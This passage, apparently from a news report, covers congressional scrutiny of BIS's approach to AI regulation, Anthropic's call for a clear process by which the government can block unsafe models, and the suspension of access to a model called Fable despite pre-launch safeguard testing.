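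Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Members of both parties had questioned BIS's approach. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set a clear and fair process.

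Testing models before release could make emergency cut-offs less common, because customers do not yet depend on an unreleased model. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before launch. But Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the order to suspend access still came within days.
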